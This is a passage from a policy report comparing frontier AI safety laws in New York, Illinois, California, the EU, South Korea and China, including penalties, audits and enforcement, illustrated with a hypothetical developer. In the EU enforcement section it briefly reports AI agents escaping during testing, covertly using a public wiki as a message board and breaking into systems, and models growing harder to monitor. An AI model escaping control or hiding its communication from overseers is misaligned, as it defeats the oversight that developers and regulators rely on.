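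### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. CSIS describes the earlier text as requiring outside evaluations and barring developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a text that took much of its language from California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other.

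Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* notes that the amendments lowered the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027. The act is therefore not yet in force.

New York's law no longer includes the outside evaluations, the ban on releasing high-risk models, or the protections for whistleblowers. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An office with its own staff could develop expertise that an attorney general with many other responsibilities may lack.

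### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state to require safety frameworks on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten subjects in California's law almost word for word. The table below draws on the statutes and on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

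| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Partly from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
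| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first reaches a size threshold, but neither Latham & Watkins nor CSIS found an audit requirement in New York's final law.

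In Illinois, the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

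The Illinois audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, so an auditor must check whether a developer followed its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Anthropic's voluntary procedural reviews have much the same limit. The audit is a process duty that mainly strengthens the developer's duty to follow its framework, because it gives the attorney general evidence of a breach that doesn't come from the developer alone.

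From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners, and filing it doesn't require the developer to show that its models are safe.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, WTOP News reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate there as well as elsewhere in the country. That is probably right for the requirement to publish a framework, since anyone can read a framework that a company has published for California.

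### Mandatory audits before and after Illinois

Legislators in all three states had earlier tried to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill from February of that year, proposed an annual audit and a published risk assessment at least every 90 days. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 required an annual audit, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists further audit proposals in bills on chatbots, health care and automated decisions. None of these bills had become law with a mandatory audit by July 2026.

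Business groups that opposed another California bill, AB 1405, argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no comprehensive standards and no robust system for disciplining bad auditors. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made a similar objection in Illinois, saying private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

These objections have some force. An auditor can easily check whether a company published a document on time, but it's much harder to judge whether a filter "reliably" stops people from getting weapons advice. The problem is worse when a framework is vague, and most are. A company that wanted a clean audit could make its promises clearer, or so loose that it could hardly break them.

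Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments postponed the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. Some of the amendments addressed concerns Anthropic had raised, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then supported the bill. This is consistent with the argument that laws pass once the leading companies find them acceptable. But concern about the technology was also growing. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

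California's audit law, Senate Bill 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards. The law does not require any developer to have an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the arrangement voluntary. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026 (chapter 179 of that year's statutes), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. He signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. CIO Dive reported that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

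Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong legal incentive to have their models certified. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law includes neither protection. This avoids the risk that developers would seek out a lenient certifier to shield them from lawsuits, but it also gives them less reason to seek certification.

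The two states' laws could still complement each other, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will have no register of approved auditors, while California will have a register but won't require frontier developers to use an auditor from it.

Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their expertise. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model it used was from the same family as those involved in the attack. The free credits don't mean that METR was biased, and the investigation might not have happened without them. But few outsiders have the money or computing power to examine a frontier developer thoroughly, and Illinois will have to decide whether such support counts as a financial interest.

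### SB 1047 and the duties that did not return

SB 53 had a much stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required safety tests before release and held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, along with some cheaper models fine-tuned from others. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

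One of its most controversial provisions would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including copies and lightly modified versions. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined, and notes that the idea went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act.

Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of a law based on training computation, but it also applies to SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenues.

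The main loss between the two bills was the state's say over what a developer must do about a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act similarly lost its ban on releasing high-risk models, which was a clear example of a risk-limit duty. CSIS illustrates why this matters with Mythos, a model that Anthropic chose to restrict, in line with its Seoul commitments. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do so, and another company might have released the model for commercial reasons.

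There was also a serious argument for leaving such duties out. A state that bans high-risk models must be able to identify them, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest that this can be hard. A legislature could respond by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but none of the three states has done so.

### Tarn under the state laws

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has revenue above $500 million, and its new model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. As before, Tarn either releases the model without the filter it promised or replaces the promise with "safeguards that Tarn considers appropriate" before releasing it.

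| Law | Kinds of duty | Tarn breaks its promise | Tarn rewrites it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, adherence and some process duties | A breach | Probably no breach, if Tarn publishes the change and its reasons in time |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same kinds | A breach | Probably no breach |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The same kinds, plus an annual audit | A breach that the auditor should report | Probably no breach, because the auditor checks compliance with the new text |
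| California SB 813 | No duty to undergo verification | No breach | No breach |
| RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it | Process and risk-limit duties, among others | Unlawful if the model counts as high-risk | The same |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Process duties, a shutdown duty and accountability for harm | Tarn must have tested the model and be able to shut it down | The same |

The transparency report makes the first case easier to prove than it would be under an adherence duty alone. When Tarn releases the model, it has to summarise its test results and the steps it took to follow its framework. An honest summary would reveal the missing filter, and claiming that the filter was ready would be a second violation. Tarn could redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it would have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

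The fines are still small. If all three states imposed their maximum fine for a single first violation, Tarn would pay $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and much less than the $20 million in sales Tarn would lose by waiting for the filter. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might find several, but Tarn's lawyers would argue that there was only one.

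If Tarn rewrites its promise first, the attorney general has a weaker case, even if the old promise is still on Tarn's website when customers start using the model. The attorney general could argue that "safeguards that Tarn considers appropriate" doesn't describe how Tarn deals with the risk, so the framework leaves out a required subject. This argument might work against an almost empty framework, but it would be weak against one that is detailed but undemanding.

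### Agreement on how to govern, and its legal force

CSIS compared nine governance frameworks: six state bills (including SB 1047 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. It found broad agreement on how to govern frontier models. All nine included a safety framework published at least in redacted form, risk assessment, and measures to reduce risk.

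The EU and the American state bills differ in what they govern. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. The EU's code covers risks such as large-scale manipulation, while the American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in most cases, loss of control. Current state bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental harm.

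The disagreement over thresholds has large practical effects. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The estimates may be wrong for newer models, but Anthropic's disclosure in December about its 2026 models suggests that the problem is real. Under SB 53, a framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so a company could qualify as a large frontier developer because of one model while most of the models it sells fall outside the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but it can't make the change itself.

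The agreement on how to govern is also weaker than it looks. Of the six state bills, only three had become law by December 2026, and only California's was in force. The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal have no legal force. Even the four shared measures are less demanding in the statutes than they might seem from CSIS's summary. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it applies safeguards and to follow that description, but it sets no minimum level of protection.

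CSIS attributes the similarities between the nine texts to what it calls coevolution, in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several of them at once. Bengio, for example, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed while those that resembled existing industry practice passed, and that later bills became more like SB 53 once it was the benchmark. The shared wording may therefore reflect what the leading companies would accept as much as what works.

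By the test set out earlier, the three states are converging on a duty to publish a framework and report serious incidents. From January 2027, at least two of them will require incident reports, and no company can end that duty by editing its framework. It is doubtful whether the penalties are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The safeguards in the frameworks fail the test more clearly, because each company still chooses them and can replace them.

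### Utah and the White House letter

The template has had less success under Republicans. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in 2026. It used California's thresholds and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Like SB 53, it would have let whistleblowers sue. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access. A House committee approved it without dissent.

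On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, although a local primary is weak evidence of what voters think of AI law.

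*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers when Illinois acted. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill anyway and blamed Congress for failing to pass one like it. The White House can discourage a Republican legislature by sending a letter, but it can't repeal a Democratic state's law that way. Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

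## The EU's code of practice, and the laws of South Korea and China

California, New York and Illinois let each company decide how much protection to promise in its framework, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their models' risks whatever they have promised. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from industry and others, and companies may sign or ignore it. This arrangement makes the EU the clearest example of co-regulation in AI.

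### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The act is strictest about "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the act. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold without a new statute, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change.

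Under the act, a provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for providers of these models. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For models that were on the market before that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

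These duties are binding by this report's definition, since a provider can't end them by changing its own documents. They are also vague, because a duty to mitigate a risk doesn't specify how much risk may remain or which tests a company must run.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of this. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models more widely.

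### What a signatory's framework must contain

A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model with systemic risk. If it has signed the code, it must have a finished safety framework no later than four weeks after the notification and two weeks before the release. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must also include:

- the points during development at which the company runs quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training, and the reasons for choosing them
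- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, with a justification
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, and how
- who is responsible for managing the risks
- how the company will update the framework

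Companies with frameworks already had to think about most of these subjects, but the forecast is less familiar. It can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to state its assumptions. A regulator that receives such forecasts from several developers has some warning of which dangers to prepare for.

Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, including some that the code requires it to consider. It then analyses each risk using outside information, tests of the model and estimates of possible harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Smaller tests continue throughout development, and the company monitors the model after release.

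According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories base the final decision on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. This is close to commitment IV of the Seoul text, and the company still sets the limit of acceptable risk. But it must justify that limit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the full, unredacted framework within five business days of its completion or any update.

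Companies therefore have a harder time weakening their frameworks than in California. A company can change the text, but each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why, and the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". That phrase is vague, and the standard might fall if all the leading companies weakened their frameworks together. One company would still find it difficult to justify a framework much weaker than its competitors'.

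The company must also review its framework within twelve months of releasing a model and every twelve months after that. It must review the framework sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed, for instance after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. Each review must list and explain every departure from the framework since the last review. Anthropic voluntarily published such a list in October 2024, when it disclosed its late tests.

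The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Once it learns of an incident, a signatory must make its first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike in California, the theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt.

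The code is also more precautionary than the American laws. Samwald and colleagues included the precautionary principle by name, for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. Its stated consequence is modest, since signatories agree only to consider where the technology is heading when they identify risks. Another passage, which could matter more, recognises that companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Anthropic's biology tests did not rule out the risk, so this passage would favour the stricter safeguards that the company applied.

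### What signing gains, and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways. The Commission also takes signatories' commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the chapter itself states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. If a European harmonised standard is published, companies that meet it will be in a stronger position, because they will be legally presumed to comply.

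A company that does not sign the code has the same duties under the act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It might show that it uses different tests that reveal the same dangers. This could be reasonable for a company with a better method, but the company must explain that method and can't point to a text that the Commission has already found adequate.

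The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must prove in other ways that it meets the rules on copyright and transparency. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies that make no model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers accept the safety chapter.

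Nine of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments are on the list, counting xAI. The other seven are G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Meta announced its refusal in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta still had not signed shortly before the enforcement powers were due to begin. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

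By December 2025 Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, yet it had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires one. Mistral may have treated the two commitments differently because the EU could fine it for failing to manage its risks, while nobody could enforce the Seoul promise. Mistral may also have a framework that only the AI Office has seen, since the code lets the company give the regulator more than it gives the public.

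The Commission could approve the code by an implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission still describes the code as voluntary.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), a year after the duties themselves. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted earlier that summer, delayed other parts of the law but did not change this date for frontier developers. It moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

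The AI Office has four main tools:

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information | Demand a provider's documents and any other information needed to check compliance |
| Evaluation | Demand access to a model and test it, or have others test it |
| Measures | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it |
| Fines | Up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

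The European Commission expects to start with technical dialogues with companies, which it says remain the "first tool of choice", and to use the formal powers when talking is not enough. This helps while the regulator is still learning how the models work, but it also carries the risk, which Braithwaite recognised, of cosy private agreements.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission turn a voluntary promise directly into a binding one. If a provider in a structured dialogue offers to take specific measures against a systemic risk, the Commission may make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. If OpenAI offered to keep a certain safeguard on Astra and the Commission made the offer binding, OpenAI could no longer drop the safeguard by revising its Preparedness Framework, and ignoring the decision would expose it to a fine. The decision would bind only OpenAI,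 but no US state law described above has a similar provision.

The Commission can require safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't set this condition for restricting or recalling a model; the Commission need only show that the step is necessary and appropriate. A court may still expect solid evidence before it lets the Commission remove a popular product. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the state usually acts after release.

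EU fines can be much larger than California's. A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could pay up to $1.2 billion. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaching the act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a required measure. Breaking the code is not itself a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that a signatory that departed from the code had also failed in its duties under the act, although the departure would be good evidence. The company has a right to reply before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

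### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and transparency. These companies had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

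Attention soon moved to the agents that had escaped over the summer. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The Commission would not say when it had received the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because the act requires companies to report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control, and added that the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

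The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in October and sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An incident-reporting duty can't do much about incidents that a company hasn't noticed.

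Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had opened no formal case against Anthropic or OpenAI. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open cases in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

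The companies may have a legal defence. The models escaped during testing, and the act has exemptions for research, so its duties may not have covered them at that point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code supports this reading, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But in court a company would argue about the act rather than the code, and judges have not yet had to decide how far the act's research exemptions go. If they read the exemptions broadly, the EU's strictest duties would not cover the loss-of-control failures that most alarmed the public in 2026.

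The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. When the chairs of the safety chapter finished it in July 2025, they supported a target of 100 staff for the AI safety unit and 200 for the teams implementing the whole act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but recruits experts from the leading companies by paying more than is usual in government and hiring faster.

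Those chairs also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or let companies contest the presumption quickly. But raising the threshold to the American level would have released several of the most capable models of 2026 from the presumption. The Commission could still have designated them one by one, but that takes staff.

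The most demanding duties also rest on companies' own declarations, a weakness that more staff would help address. Researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders pointing this out. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results. The AI Office already has some help, including a panel of 60 independent scientists and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

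### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, brought its AI Basic Act into force on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act concerns industrial policy, the labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending. One article deals with very capable systems. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

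These are process duties, similar in substance to the EU's. The developer does not have to publish a framework, follow one it has published, or get approval to release a system. However, the ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation.

A company that ignores such an order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Korean law is therefore binding but gives companies almost no financial reason to comply. A large company might comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government, particularly if it is a Korean company such as Naver or Samsung. The law's threshold is also as high as California's, so it could miss some of the most capable models.

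### Pledges, standards and registration in China

China has company pledges, state standards and binding rules, which deal with different dangers. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and protect their data and infrastructure. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they could not keep risk below them.

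A national standards committee covers the severe risks in more detail in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The framework addresses loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, had published a fuller framework, also voluntary, with thresholds much like those of American developers.

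China's binding rules are strict but have a different purpose from the voluntary safety frameworks. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice a chatbot can't launch widely without official consent, which is closer to a risk-limit duty than anything in the EU or the United States. But the assessment concentrates on the content a service provides to users, including political content, discrimination and personal data. It does not cover whether the underlying model could escape its developer's control, and it does not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

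China could extend the same system to catastrophic risks mainly by adding new tests, since it already has registration, assessors and companies used to waiting for consent. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The announcement itself imposed no duty on developers.

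### Tarn in Brussels, Seoul and Beijing

Suppose Tarn offers its new model in the EU, South Korea and China, and the model is large enough to meet both the European and the Korean thresholds. As before, Tarn either breaks its promise about the filter or rewrites the promise first.

| Rule | Kinds of duty | Tarn breaks its promise | Tarn rewrites it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if Tarn signed the code | Process duties, with a promise under the code to follow its framework | Good evidence that Tarn failed to mitigate a risk | Little help, because the new text must still be state-of-the-art |
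| EU AI Act, if Tarn did not sign | Process duties | A breach unless Tarn can show that other measures are adequate | Same result as without the rewrite |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Process duties | A breach if Tarn failed to reduce the risk, whatever it promised | Same result as without the rewrite |
| Chinese company pledges | None | A broken promise at most | No promise to break |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | Official consent, mainly concerning content | Unlawful only if Tarn skips or fails the assessment | Same result as without the rewrite |

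In the EU, rewriting the text would no longer free Tarn from its obligation, because the act requires it to mitigate the biological risk it found in its own tests, whether or not it ever mentioned a filter. If Tarn had signed the code, it would also have to send the AI Office the weakened text and its reasons for the change within five business days. It could leave the code to avoid that, but its duties under the act would remain.

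Whether the EU would stop the release is less certain. Tarn doesn't have to wait for approval, so the model could be on sale for months while the Commission asks questions, evaluates it and hears Tarn's defence. With revenue of $500 million, Tarn would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is probably less than the $20 million in sales it would lose by waiting for the filter. Tarn would have more to fear from a recall, because it could lose the whole European market for that model.

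The Korean ministry could order Tarn to fix the problem, but the fine for refusing would be about a thousandth of what waiting would cost. In China, Tarn would need government approval before offering the model to the public, and officials might well refuse a service that gave out weapons advice. But they could also approve it if it passed the content tests and nobody had asked the right questions about biology.

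## The choice before the US federal government

The EU and South Korea each apply one law to frontier developers across their whole territory. The United States has no such federal law. Its frontier safety statutes come from California, New York and Illinois. Congress could override them, which is called preemption, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over state law.

Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor overrides only weaker state laws, while a ceiling overrides stricter ones too. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under a floor, California's 15-day deadline would give way, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours, which a ceiling would prohibit. Congress could also set a ceiling without imposing any federal duties, which would leave mainly developers' own promises in place.

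### Orders and lawsuits against state laws

The first proposals in Congress would have limited state AI regulation while adding almost no federal requirements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

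President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws counted as "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC's argument is strong because an executive order isn't a statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

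Pressure can change state law without a court ruling, though. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broad law that wasn't aimed at frontier models. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that EPIC said lacked many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC objected that the commission has no such power either.

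On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it could not set itself. The framework changed no state law. Kevin Frazier, an adjunct fellow at the Cato Institute, welcomed it, arguing that state regulation driven by fear would stifle the country's AI hopes with red tape. EPIC said it offered little protection.

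### Voluntary tests with unpublished rules

At the start of June 2026 Trump signed Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, an order that dealt with the models themselves. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, though they may decline, and it has the National Security Agency write classified benchmarks for hacking ability. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework a day after the order was signed.

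One reason to keep such tests secret is that a developer could train a model to do well on a published one. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a bad test. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes a critique of the order for combining the roles of setting the standard and checking models against it. The order also has no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who take part. The critique proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors.

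The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, has separate voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 4 August the White House called in the leading companies to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller developers. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, concluded that a voluntary and unpublished testing framework would reassure nobody (Cato Institute, *Cato's Londoño*).

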